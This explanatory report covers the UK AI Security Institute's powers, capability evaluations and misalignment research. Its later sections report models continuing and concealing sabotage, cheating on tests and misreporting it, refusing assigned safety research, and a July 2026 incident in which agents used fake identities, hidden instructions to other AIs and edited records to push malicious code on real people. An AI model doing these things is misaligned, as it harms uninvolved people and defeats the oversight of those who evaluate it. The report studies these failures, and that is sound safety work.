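As of early December 2026, British law does not give AISI the right to test models. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee have asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. They listed ten weaknesses in the present system, including the lack of legal powers to access models and of independent checks on developers' safety claims, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the MPs found that companies set different thresholds for what counts as unsafe and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

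The committee wants a separate regulator, rather than AISI, to have powers to require independent verification, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit a release. Ministers would decide which risks the country should accept, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. This division seems sensible, since it might preserve some of the frankness that companies now show AISI. They would probably still become less frank, because they would know that what they showed AISI could reach the regulator.

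The government has so far preferred persuasion and international agreement. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for four international "guardrails", one of which would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Companies can choose whether to accept that help. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

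Some developers may be more ready for a law than ministers are. Two months after Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI legislation. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the November essay proposed principles including testing, audits and independent evaluators.

A British law would help most when a company itself chooses to refuse testing. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and most developers would probably accept that to keep their British customers. The law would help less if Washington told a company not to share a model. The company would then have to disobey one of the governments or keep the model out of Britain, and AISI would still not have tested it.

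## What has the institute found about dangerous capabilities?

AISI has found rapid improvement in every dangerous capability it has tested. The evidence is strongest for cyber attacks, where AI agents can now carry out simulated break-ins from start to finish. In biology, models outperform experts on written tests, but AISI has published much less about what people can do in a laboratory with a model's help. Scores for self-replication and persuasion have risen, but these scores are harder to connect with real harm.

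Many of the figures come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. AISI warns that the report may underestimate the most that models can do, and that good results in a controlled test may not carry over to the real world. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) is therefore too strong in calling the report a "clear, authoritative picture" of what such systems can do.

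### Cyber attacks

AISI grades many of its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. In late 2023, the best models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which correspond to one to three years of professional experience. Two years later, the best models solved about half. In 2025, AISI tested the first model to solve any expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

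Success rates stop being informative once models solve nearly every task, so AISI also measures the length of the tasks models can complete. AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies this measure to a set of self-contained hacking exercises, defining each task's length as the time a human expert would need. Staff timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

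Each model then attempts the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The number of tokens is a rough measure of how much computing the model uses. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so staff fit a falling curve that relates task length to the chance of success. The length at which this curve crosses 80% is the model's 80% time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes, so the model would solve about four in five similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The time horizon does not measure how long the model itself would work.

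To estimate the speed of progress, staff take the most capable models of each period and fit an exponential curve to their horizons:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and T is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale the curve becomes a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is about 2.8-fold growth in a year. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months, or almost 6-fold growth in a year. Some of the difference probably comes from the periods the estimates cover. The 8-month trend in AISI's Trends Report starts in early 2023, while the 4.7-month trend starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. If progress was slower before then, leaving out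 the earlier models would shorten the estimated doubling time even if nothing had changed between November and February.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. It is difficult to know by how much, because the exercises had become too easy. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five. AISI could not tell at what length these models would start to fail, or whether they had begun a faster trend.

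The 4.7-month estimate looks fairly solid. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months using software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons. This makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of AISI's own exercises.

Solving one exercise is much easier than attacking an organisation, which takes many steps in the right order. AISI tests agents on these longer attacks in simulated networks called cyber ranges. In one range, "The Last Ones", an agent must complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

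In late 2025, agents still did poorly on this kind of test. On one range with nine stages, they increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom the other two. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

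Both models completed the attack at least once, and an attacker who is free to keep trying may need only one success. Ten attempts per model are too few to establish that Mythos Preview was the better attacker, because the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 26% to 88% for 6 successes in 10 and from about 7% to 65% for 3 in 10.

Nobody defended the networks in these tests, so the agents could keep trying after failed attempts that might have got a real attacker noticed and locked out. The agents also started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain. AISI also gave the models initial access to Zero Energy, the more realistic network it used in November 2026.

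### How a limit on computing changes the score

AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones, but the limit makes models look weaker than they are. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, had already warned evaluators that they needed large token budgets. For *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI staff then ran models on several sets of tasks at many token limits to see how the scores changed.

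Scores in cyber, software and mathematics kept rising. About 8% of AISI's cyber exercises were solved only when agents could use 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. On two public software tests, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25%.

The number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. AISI fitted a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an agent that fails one of them may have lacked the ability or may have run out of tokens. No model completed "The Last Ones" with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a tester who had stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could carry out the attack.

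Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate needs some caution, because in May the longest exercise in the set took 12 hours and the estimate may depend on extending the curve beyond the data.

The limit also affects how fast progress appears, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models from the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A change of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. AISI's published doubling times therefore depend partly on how it ran the tests.

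More computing does not help on every test. On HealthBench, a public test of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it works. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

Elicitation depends on computing and also on the agent's scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions. AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one model and raised the model's score on a set of practice cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Their best scaffold could reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one needed.

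AISI uses two methods to find what automated scores miss. According to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, teams of cyber and AI experts work directly with a model to find the most it can do and how little human help it needs. Staff also read records of what agents did, partly to catch bugs, which AISI has found can stop an agent from solving a task. The records can also show when an agent has cheated by solving a task without using the skill the task was supposed to test.

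### Biology and chemistry

AISI discloses less about its work on "dual-use science", its term for research that can serve both good and harmful purposes, than about its cyber tests. Its research agenda leaves out the details. This secrecy makes sense, but it means outsiders have to take much of the evidence on trust.

The published results mostly come from written tests. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry, on topics such as experimental design and laboratory techniques. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. According to AISI, the best models scored well below these experts in biology in 2022, overtook them in early 2024, and had beaten them by up to 60% by late 2025. That margin is relative to the experts' score, so it implies that the best model got about 61% of the biology questions right.

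Models also became good at giving advice when an experiment goes wrong. The first model to beat experts on AISI's troubleshooting questions appeared in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested could beat them. A novice in a laboratory might struggle to describe a problem in words, so AISI also wrote questions with pictures. Models overtook the experts on those in mid-2025.

For a harder test, AISI asked models to write full protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Two AI graders scored each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant it lacked something essential. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI had people try some of them in a laboratory, which helps check the scores because an AI grader may give high scores to instructions that only sound convincing. AISI has not published how many of the protocols worked.

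Models were less capable when a task had many connected parts. In a 2025 test of genetic design, agents with search and other tools could find the pieces they needed online but struggled to put them together in the right order. Later progress in cyber ranges suggests that long tasks may soon stop being an obstacle.

### Can agents rebuild specialised biological tools?

Chatbots could help someone misuse biology, and so could the specialised AI models that scientists build to predict or design proteins and other molecules. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity experts at first separated the two risks. Chatbots might "raise the floor" by making knowledge available to novices, while specialised models might "raise the ceiling" for experts. Coding agents complicate this division because they could help people modify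 or build harmful biological tools and so get around the safeguards on existing ones.

AISI published two studies related to this problem in October 2026. The first, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), tested whether coding agents could rebuild a biological tool from a description. Some developers publish a paper about their tool but keep the code private, either to sell it or to prevent misuse. If an agent can rebuild the tool from the paper, keeping the code private offers little protection.

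The researchers, from AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, chose three tools. One was an unnamed commercial program for designing molecules. The others were ProteinMPNN, which finds a protein sequence to fit a given shape, and RFdiffusion3, a more complex tool that generates protein structures. Each agent received training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the paper's abstract or the whole paper, but had no internet access. The researchers then scored one function of the rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's score.

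| Agent (average of three attempts with the full paper) | Molecule design tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, by copying known structures |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

The agents did well on the two simpler tools, at an average cost of less than $20 per attempt. A score above 100% does not mean that the agent built a better tool, because it concentrated on the one measure that the researchers scored, while the original developers also had other aims.

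No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3, although the scores alone made it look as if some had. GPT-5.6 Sol got almost full marks by returning known protein structures instead of generating new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% on its best attempt, but nearly all of its structures lacked a feature common in natural proteins. The researchers found these failures by checking what the tools produced as well as the main score.

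The amount of published information made less difference than one might expect. On ProteinMPNN, agents averaged 84.5% with only the abstract and 92.2% with the full paper. The agents may have remembered the tool from training, since Muthupandiyan and colleagues found signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts. But memory is a weaker explanation for the results on the commercial tool, because its code was never public and only 3 of 24 attempts showed such signs.

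The study tests only one function in each of three tools, and a molecule that passes computer checks may do nothing in a living cell. The study is better evidence that keeping code private is a weak barrier than that agents can build dangerous tools.

The second study tested whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data can safeguard open-weight biological models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. The models trained without viral proteins were worse at predictions about those proteins than the models trained with them, but about as good at predictions about other proteins.

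The effect was greater in larger models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. They improved as much as the unfiltered ones on other proteins.

However, when the researchers trained the filtered models further on the missing data, the models regained almost all of the lost performance. This took less than $80 of computing, even for the largest model.

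Earlier work on text models gave more reason for hope. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, proposed data filtering as a stronger safeguard than safety training, which a few dozen steps of hostile training can often undo. According to Maiwald and colleagues, undoing the filtering took up to 10,000 steps, but they calculate that this would also cost less than $100, which is still cheap for anyone with the skill and the data.

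Access to data may matter most. The filtered protein models recovered only because the researchers had the missing sequences, and the coding agents in *ReproBAIT* received their training data ready for use. Both groups of researchers therefore suggest restricting access to data as a possible safeguard. But most of the relevant protein data is already public, so new controls could probably protect only data that scientists have not yet released.

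Maiwald and colleagues also caution that they measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. No existing benchmark connects the two for this kind of model. They trained only one model for each combination of size and data, and all the models belonged to one family.

### Self-replication

An AI system that could copy itself to other computers would be hard to shut down. AISI built a set of tests called RepliBench to find out how close models are to doing this. Staff divided self-replication into four parts. A model would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtain computing power to run on, install itself there, and keep its access.

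Each part contains smaller tasks, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI uses mock websites and networks for many of them, so a model can attempt them without doing them for real. In one test, a model has to smuggle out a set of weights while completing a legitimate job, without another AI model detecting it.

The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of RepliBench's 20 tests. By the summer of 2025, two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. A 60% average does not mean that a model has a 60% chance of copying itself, because self-replication takes several steps. If it took only four, and a model had an independent 60% chance at each, the model would complete all four about 13% of the time.

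In 2025, models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves and keeping access. To replicate outside a test, they would have to complete every stage undetected, which AISI judged unlikely. AISI had also seen no evidence at that time that a model would try to replicate unless someone told it to.

Models have also become better at working on their own. In late 2023, they almost never completed software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time. This may be a better reason for concern than the RepliBench average, because a model would need this ability to combine the separate skills that RepliBench tests.

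### Persuasion

AISI tests persuasion on people instead of simulated targets. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, participants gave their views on political issues before and after talking with an AI model. The researchers compared the changes with those in a control group.

Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training for persuasion made a bigger difference than size. According to AISI, such training could make small models that anyone can download as persuasive as much larger ones. A government therefore can't deal with political persuasion by AI by watching only the few companies that build the largest models.

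The most persuasive strategy was to fill the conversation with facts and figures that sounded checkable. Models that used it also made more false claims. This is worrying because people may be less skeptical when someone appears to offer evidence. However, the experiment measured what people said soon after a conversation the researchers had arranged. An election campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

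In another study, AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of chatbot users had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to about 13% of eligible voters. It also ran randomised trials in which some people researched political issues with AI and others searched the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe more true claims and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount.

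The two studies are compatible, because the danger depends mainly on who instructs the chatbot. A chatbot that tries to answer a question may inform people, but a similar one may mislead them if its operator has told it to persuade.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Companies can put filters and monitoring around a closed model, but users can easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. The time open models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore roughly how long society has to prepare before a capability is available without safeguards. AISI mentions the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its wide availability.

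In December 2025, AISI used other organisations' data to put open models' general lag at four to eight months. The lower figure came from a broad index of benchmarks and the higher one from METR's longer tasks. The figures may differ because developers tune open models for well-known benchmarks, or because open models are weaker at long tasks.

Open models' lag behind the best closed models in cyber capability seems to be shrinking. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, an open model that far behind would have a time horizon between about a third and a half of the best closed model's. A hospital that learns from the institute that a frontier model can break into networks like its own may have only about half a year before anyone can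 download a similar model.

### Do high scores mean real harm?

Sceptics can fairly object that even if a model answers every question about a pathogen correctly, a terrorist would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. AISI largely agrees, and writes that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the help that a researcher with a PhD can give in a laboratory. Its Trends Report adds that cost, delays and the difficulty of fitting AI into a larger operation may also make models less effective in practice.

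AISI's tests can also understate what a model can do. This is partly because computing is limited, and partly because AISI often lacks the access it would need to train a model further for a particular task. Low scores should therefore be treated with caution, as well as high ones.

Studies with human participants are the best way to narrow this gap, because they measure how much a model adds to what people can do without it. In one study, AISI asked people without expertise to write laboratory protocols in virology. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the result would imply about 34% in the AI group. AISI does not give the actual percentages, which matter a great deal for judging the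 danger.

A written protocol is also only a plan, but AISI reports from internal studies that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. These studies are closer to the real danger, but the published summary gives no success rates and no comparison with novices who worked without AI. The people who used the model most may also have been the most determined, and might have done better anyway. AISI says it wants to publish more of this research, and a full account would be more informative than more exam scores.

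In 2025 AISI also planned to compare how well less skilled people carry out cyber attacks when they have AI and when they have only the internet. The study would help show whether AI enables new attackers or mainly makes existing ones faster. It would be less informative about agents that work alone, which AISI plans to test in new cyber ranges with active defences.

For cyber attacks, though, the evidence no longer comes only from tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company with its own defences. One incident is not enough to estimate how often an agent would succeed against other companies, but it makes the objection that the tests are artificial much weaker for cyber attacks than for biology.

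## How does it study whether models misbehave of their own accord?

AISI puts models in situations where they could break rules or harm people, without instructing them to, and counts how often they do. Its early results were mostly reassuring, because no model sabotaged safety research unprompted. The results from the summer of 2026 were worse. Every model AISI checked for cheating had tried to cheat on cyber tests, and in July agents in one of AISI's tests targeted real people and organisations on the internet.

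### Why a tendency is harder to measure than an ability

A tester can show that a model is able to break into a network by asking it to do so and seeing it succeed once, but no single run can settle whether it would break in unasked. AISI staff call this second question "a significantly harder scientific problem" in *Investigating models for misalignment*, from November 2025.

One difficulty is that bad behaviour may be rare. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000, a tester who runs 300 tasks has about a three-in-four chance of seeing no misbehaviour. A company whose agents do a million such tasks a year would have about 1,000 cases.

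Behaviour also depends on the setting. A model may follow a rule when the instructions state it plainly but break it when they are vague or the task is almost impossible. A rate of misbehaviour therefore applies to the situations tested, and may be very different in others.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. It might then behave better than usual, or worse because it assumes the victims are imaginary. Tests are difficult to hide. In April 2026 AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had worked out AISI's name and the identity of a human operator from inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), despite measures to prevent this.

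By May 2025, AISI's research agenda included the tendency of models towards "severely misaligned actions". That December, AISI reported that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, which researchers call sandbagging, but that it had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. The UK government announced at the time that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour", but at least one had by the end of July 2026.

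### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AI companies already use models to help with research, including research on making later models safe. A model that had learned to protect its own abilities, or those of its successors, could undermine this work by adding subtle bugs to monitoring software or tampering with training data.

In November 2025 AISI tested whether three Anthropic models would misbehave of their own accord: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, with tasks such as adjusting the behaviour and autonomy of a hypothetical future model. Staff built the simulation on Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool.

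The researchers also checked what might show the models that they were being tested. They took summaries of real coding tasks that AISI had given to Anthropic's coding agent and ran them in the simulated workplace. The models could not reliably tell the results from records of real use, but they could still pick out the safety research scenarios when asked to. This means the tasks gave the test away, rather than the simulated workplace. The problem is hard to fix because a test of sabotage has to include something worth sabotaging.

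None of the three models sabotaged the research. The full account, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), covers four models and also reports no confirmed case of sabotage. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the work, citing concerns about the direction of the research or their involvement in their own training. Open refusal is much safer than secret sabotage, though it would still be a nuisance for a company that relied on these models for safety research. AISI also warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success, and that the test might not catch this.

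AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) expanded the test to 297 scenarios. The scenarios differed in the research's purpose and method, and in whether the research threatened the tested model's continued operation. Staff ran them on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and on pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Each model carried out whole tasks alone. Other AI models then graded the records, and people reviewed the grades.

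Again, no model sabotaged anything unprompted. The graders flagged some cases, but staff reviewed them and concluded they were grading errors. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 also almost never refused the work. If AISI ran each scenario once, zero cases in 297 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1% in situations like these. More runs would lower that limit, but would not show what a model does in situations the scenarios don't cover.

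AISI then made the test harder to pass. Staff used a separate model to write realistic records of an agent that had started to sabotage its task. They cut each record off partway through and gave it to the tested model as its own history. The model could then correct the damage or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 0%.

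Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing. AISI looked at cases where the earlier history included reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on with the sabotage. In 65% of these cases, Mythos Preview's private reasoning mentioned sabotage while its visible work looked innocent. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 5% to 8%. AISI does not know why the models differ.

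A model in normal use would rarely inherit a half-finished act of sabotage, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often Mythos Preview would sabotage research. This might happen, though, when several models work on the same project. AISI suspects that models that continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it in some untested situation, but it calls this an open question.

### What makes misbehaviour more likely?

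Counting a model's bad actions does not show why it took them. A model that deletes a message about plans to restrict it may be resisting control or may have misunderstood its instructions. In *Propensity Inference* (April 2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues tried to separate such explanations by changing one feature of a situation at a time and measuring the effect.

The researchers built 11 test environments and chose 12 features that they could vary independently. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to a model with goals of its own. These included a conflict between the model's aims and its operators' aims, a threat to the model's continued operation, and human monitoring. The other six were non-strategic, such as the date of the scenario or an explicit instruction to avoid actions that people would disapprove of. They switched the features on and off at random in more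 than 600,000 runs, about 26,000 for each of 23 models.

Random switching lets a statistical model estimate the effect of each feature without testing every combination. In a simple version, if p is the chance of misbehaviour, the equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂x₁₂

Each x is 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and each b gives the size of that feature's effect. Raising e to the power b gives an odds ratio. The two strongest strategic features, explicit goals and conflict with the operators, had odds ratios of roughly 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a 4% rate of misbehaviour to about 6%, or a 40% rate to 50%.

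Strategic features explained roughly half of the changes in behaviour, and between about 30% and 70% for many of the individual models. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* warns that a different choice of 12 features might have produced a different split. The effects of individual features are easier to interpret. Models misbehaved more when they had a goal that misbehaviour would serve, which is some evidence against the view that every bad action is a misunderstanding. They misbehaved less when their instructions forbade it, and when their instructions encouraged them to consult people.

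More capable models were not more strategic overall, though they seemed somewhat more sensitive to goal conflict. The study cannot show what causes the effect. A conflict might make a model pursue its own goal, or it might only draw the model's attention to the message it could delete.

### Cheating on tests

By July 2026 AISI could also look for bad behaviour in tests it had designed for another purpose. In its cyber tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system, within limits set by the task. Nobody had told the models to cheat, and AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside those limits or broke an explicit rule to take a shortcut.

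An AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions and flagged possible cheating. Staff improved the monitor several times and checked it against examples they had found by hand. It may still have missed some cases, so the rates are minimum estimates.

The study ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 475 times each, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). All five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%, which would be about 67 runs. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system that was not the target, and probing the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI concluded that both training methods and ability matter.

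AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes while it works) was not a reliable check either. Models often cheated without writing anything about it, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

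Cheating can also inflate capability scores. AISI says it reviews the records by hand before publishing capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them. The US centre, then called CAISI, had the same problem and built a tool to search old test records for cheating. In this area, British research on risk and American research on measurement are nearly the same.

AISI apparently worried too little about one case, in which a configuration error had made a task impossible to solve. The model persisted, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI admitted that it could have worked against less secure systems. Four days after AISI published this account on 21 July 2026, its agents began acting against strangers.

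### The incident of July 2026

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It set each agent a task such as finding a protected piece of data. Staff switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, and gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work as a skilled human attacker would.

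According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of one sustained attempt by a Mythos 5 agent to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

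The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. It tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might follow them, and it left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3% of its 35, but some runs influenced others, so they were not all independent trials. The gap between the models is still informative, especially since Mythos 5 was also unusually aggressive in later experiments.

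The people affected had not agreed to take part in a test. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect outside the test. It also admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the actions from succeeding.

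On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through a network used to hide the source of traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They later told GitHub, contacted the affected parties and helped to remove what the agent had left behind. AISI also planned an independent review with the research non-profit METR.

### Why did Mythos 5 do it?

AISI's first explanation was that the agent kept looking for ways to finish its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no solution within the intended limits. The agent also had internet access and no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone. But the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because the agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

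Waseem Ahmed, an engineer at the company Secure, told IT Brief UK that "AI went rogue" misses what happened, because the agent was pursuing a goal and had not turned evil. He is right about the motive, but that is not very comforting, because a model that deceives strangers to finish an assigned task can harm people without hating them.

It is harder to establish what the agent believed. If it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, it had mostly misperceived its situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published on 23 October, examined this question in simulated replications of the original test.

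Researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far. In some runs they let it continue, and in others they asked whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked in other runs, it said an attack would harm real people.

AISI also repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attacks did not fall. If a mistaken belief had caused the attacks, the edits should have reduced them. Mythos 5 gave faulty reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, but never for concluding that they were real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning because the errors all favoured continuing with the task.

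The argument is fairly strong, but the targets in the replications really were simulated, so a model that noticed this would have reached the right conclusion for bad reasons. The original incident does not have this weakness because its targets were real people, but AISI still could not say when the agent had understood that.

Anthropic's own analysis found "severe overreach and dishonesty", in the words of *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). Anthropic replayed the record of the incident from a particular point. Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari). The 83% applies to a model that has already tried and failed to solve the task by other means, so it does not measure how likely Mythos 5 is to attack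 someone when it begins a new job.

Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An improvement due to training should carry over to real work, but one due to awareness of the test may disappear when the model believes nobody is testing it.

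Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies, though less often than in Mythos 5. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. This seems wise because Mythos 5 also wrote such things about real people.

### What the incident cost, and what AISI changed

AISI is too generous in describing the incident as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover "in a controlled evaluation". It did not control what the agents did on the internet, was not testing for this behaviour, and learned of the attack from general security monitoring, up to three days after the activity began. The maintainer and the other people the agent contacted bore part of the burden of a British government test.

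AISI accepts much of this criticism. It admits that it judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. Nobody was watching the runs live with tools that could have blocked the attack. The case AISI described on 21 July had already combined an impossible task with code on an outside internet service, so the incident seems to have been at least partly foreseeable.

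Companies with far more money than AISI made similar mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in its own cyber tests, where it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error had connected Claude to the open internet. AISI, by contrast, had granted internet access deliberately.

After the incident, AISI promised to require staff to justify internet access each time. It started building finer network controls into its cyber ranges and introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run. It also added checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route, and began searching past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. On 1 October it published an update on these changes and the remaining work. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that it ran its November tests on the Zero Energy network "with the internet off".

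The checks on how staff set up tasks look less reliable. The set-up error in the November test was at least the third that AISI had disclosed in five months.

Safety precautions also make tests less realistic. Human attackers use the internet, so an agent tested without it may look weaker than it would be if attackers were using it. AISI can provide a simulated internet instead, but that gives the model more chances to notice that its environment isn't real.

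### GPT-6 Astra and the simulated attacks

AISI had already tried a fully simulated approach in September 2026, when it tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release to see whether the model would behave as others had in the summer's incidents. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the test, which used Petri, in which language models simulate the whole scenario. The agent's actions had no effect outside the simulation. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

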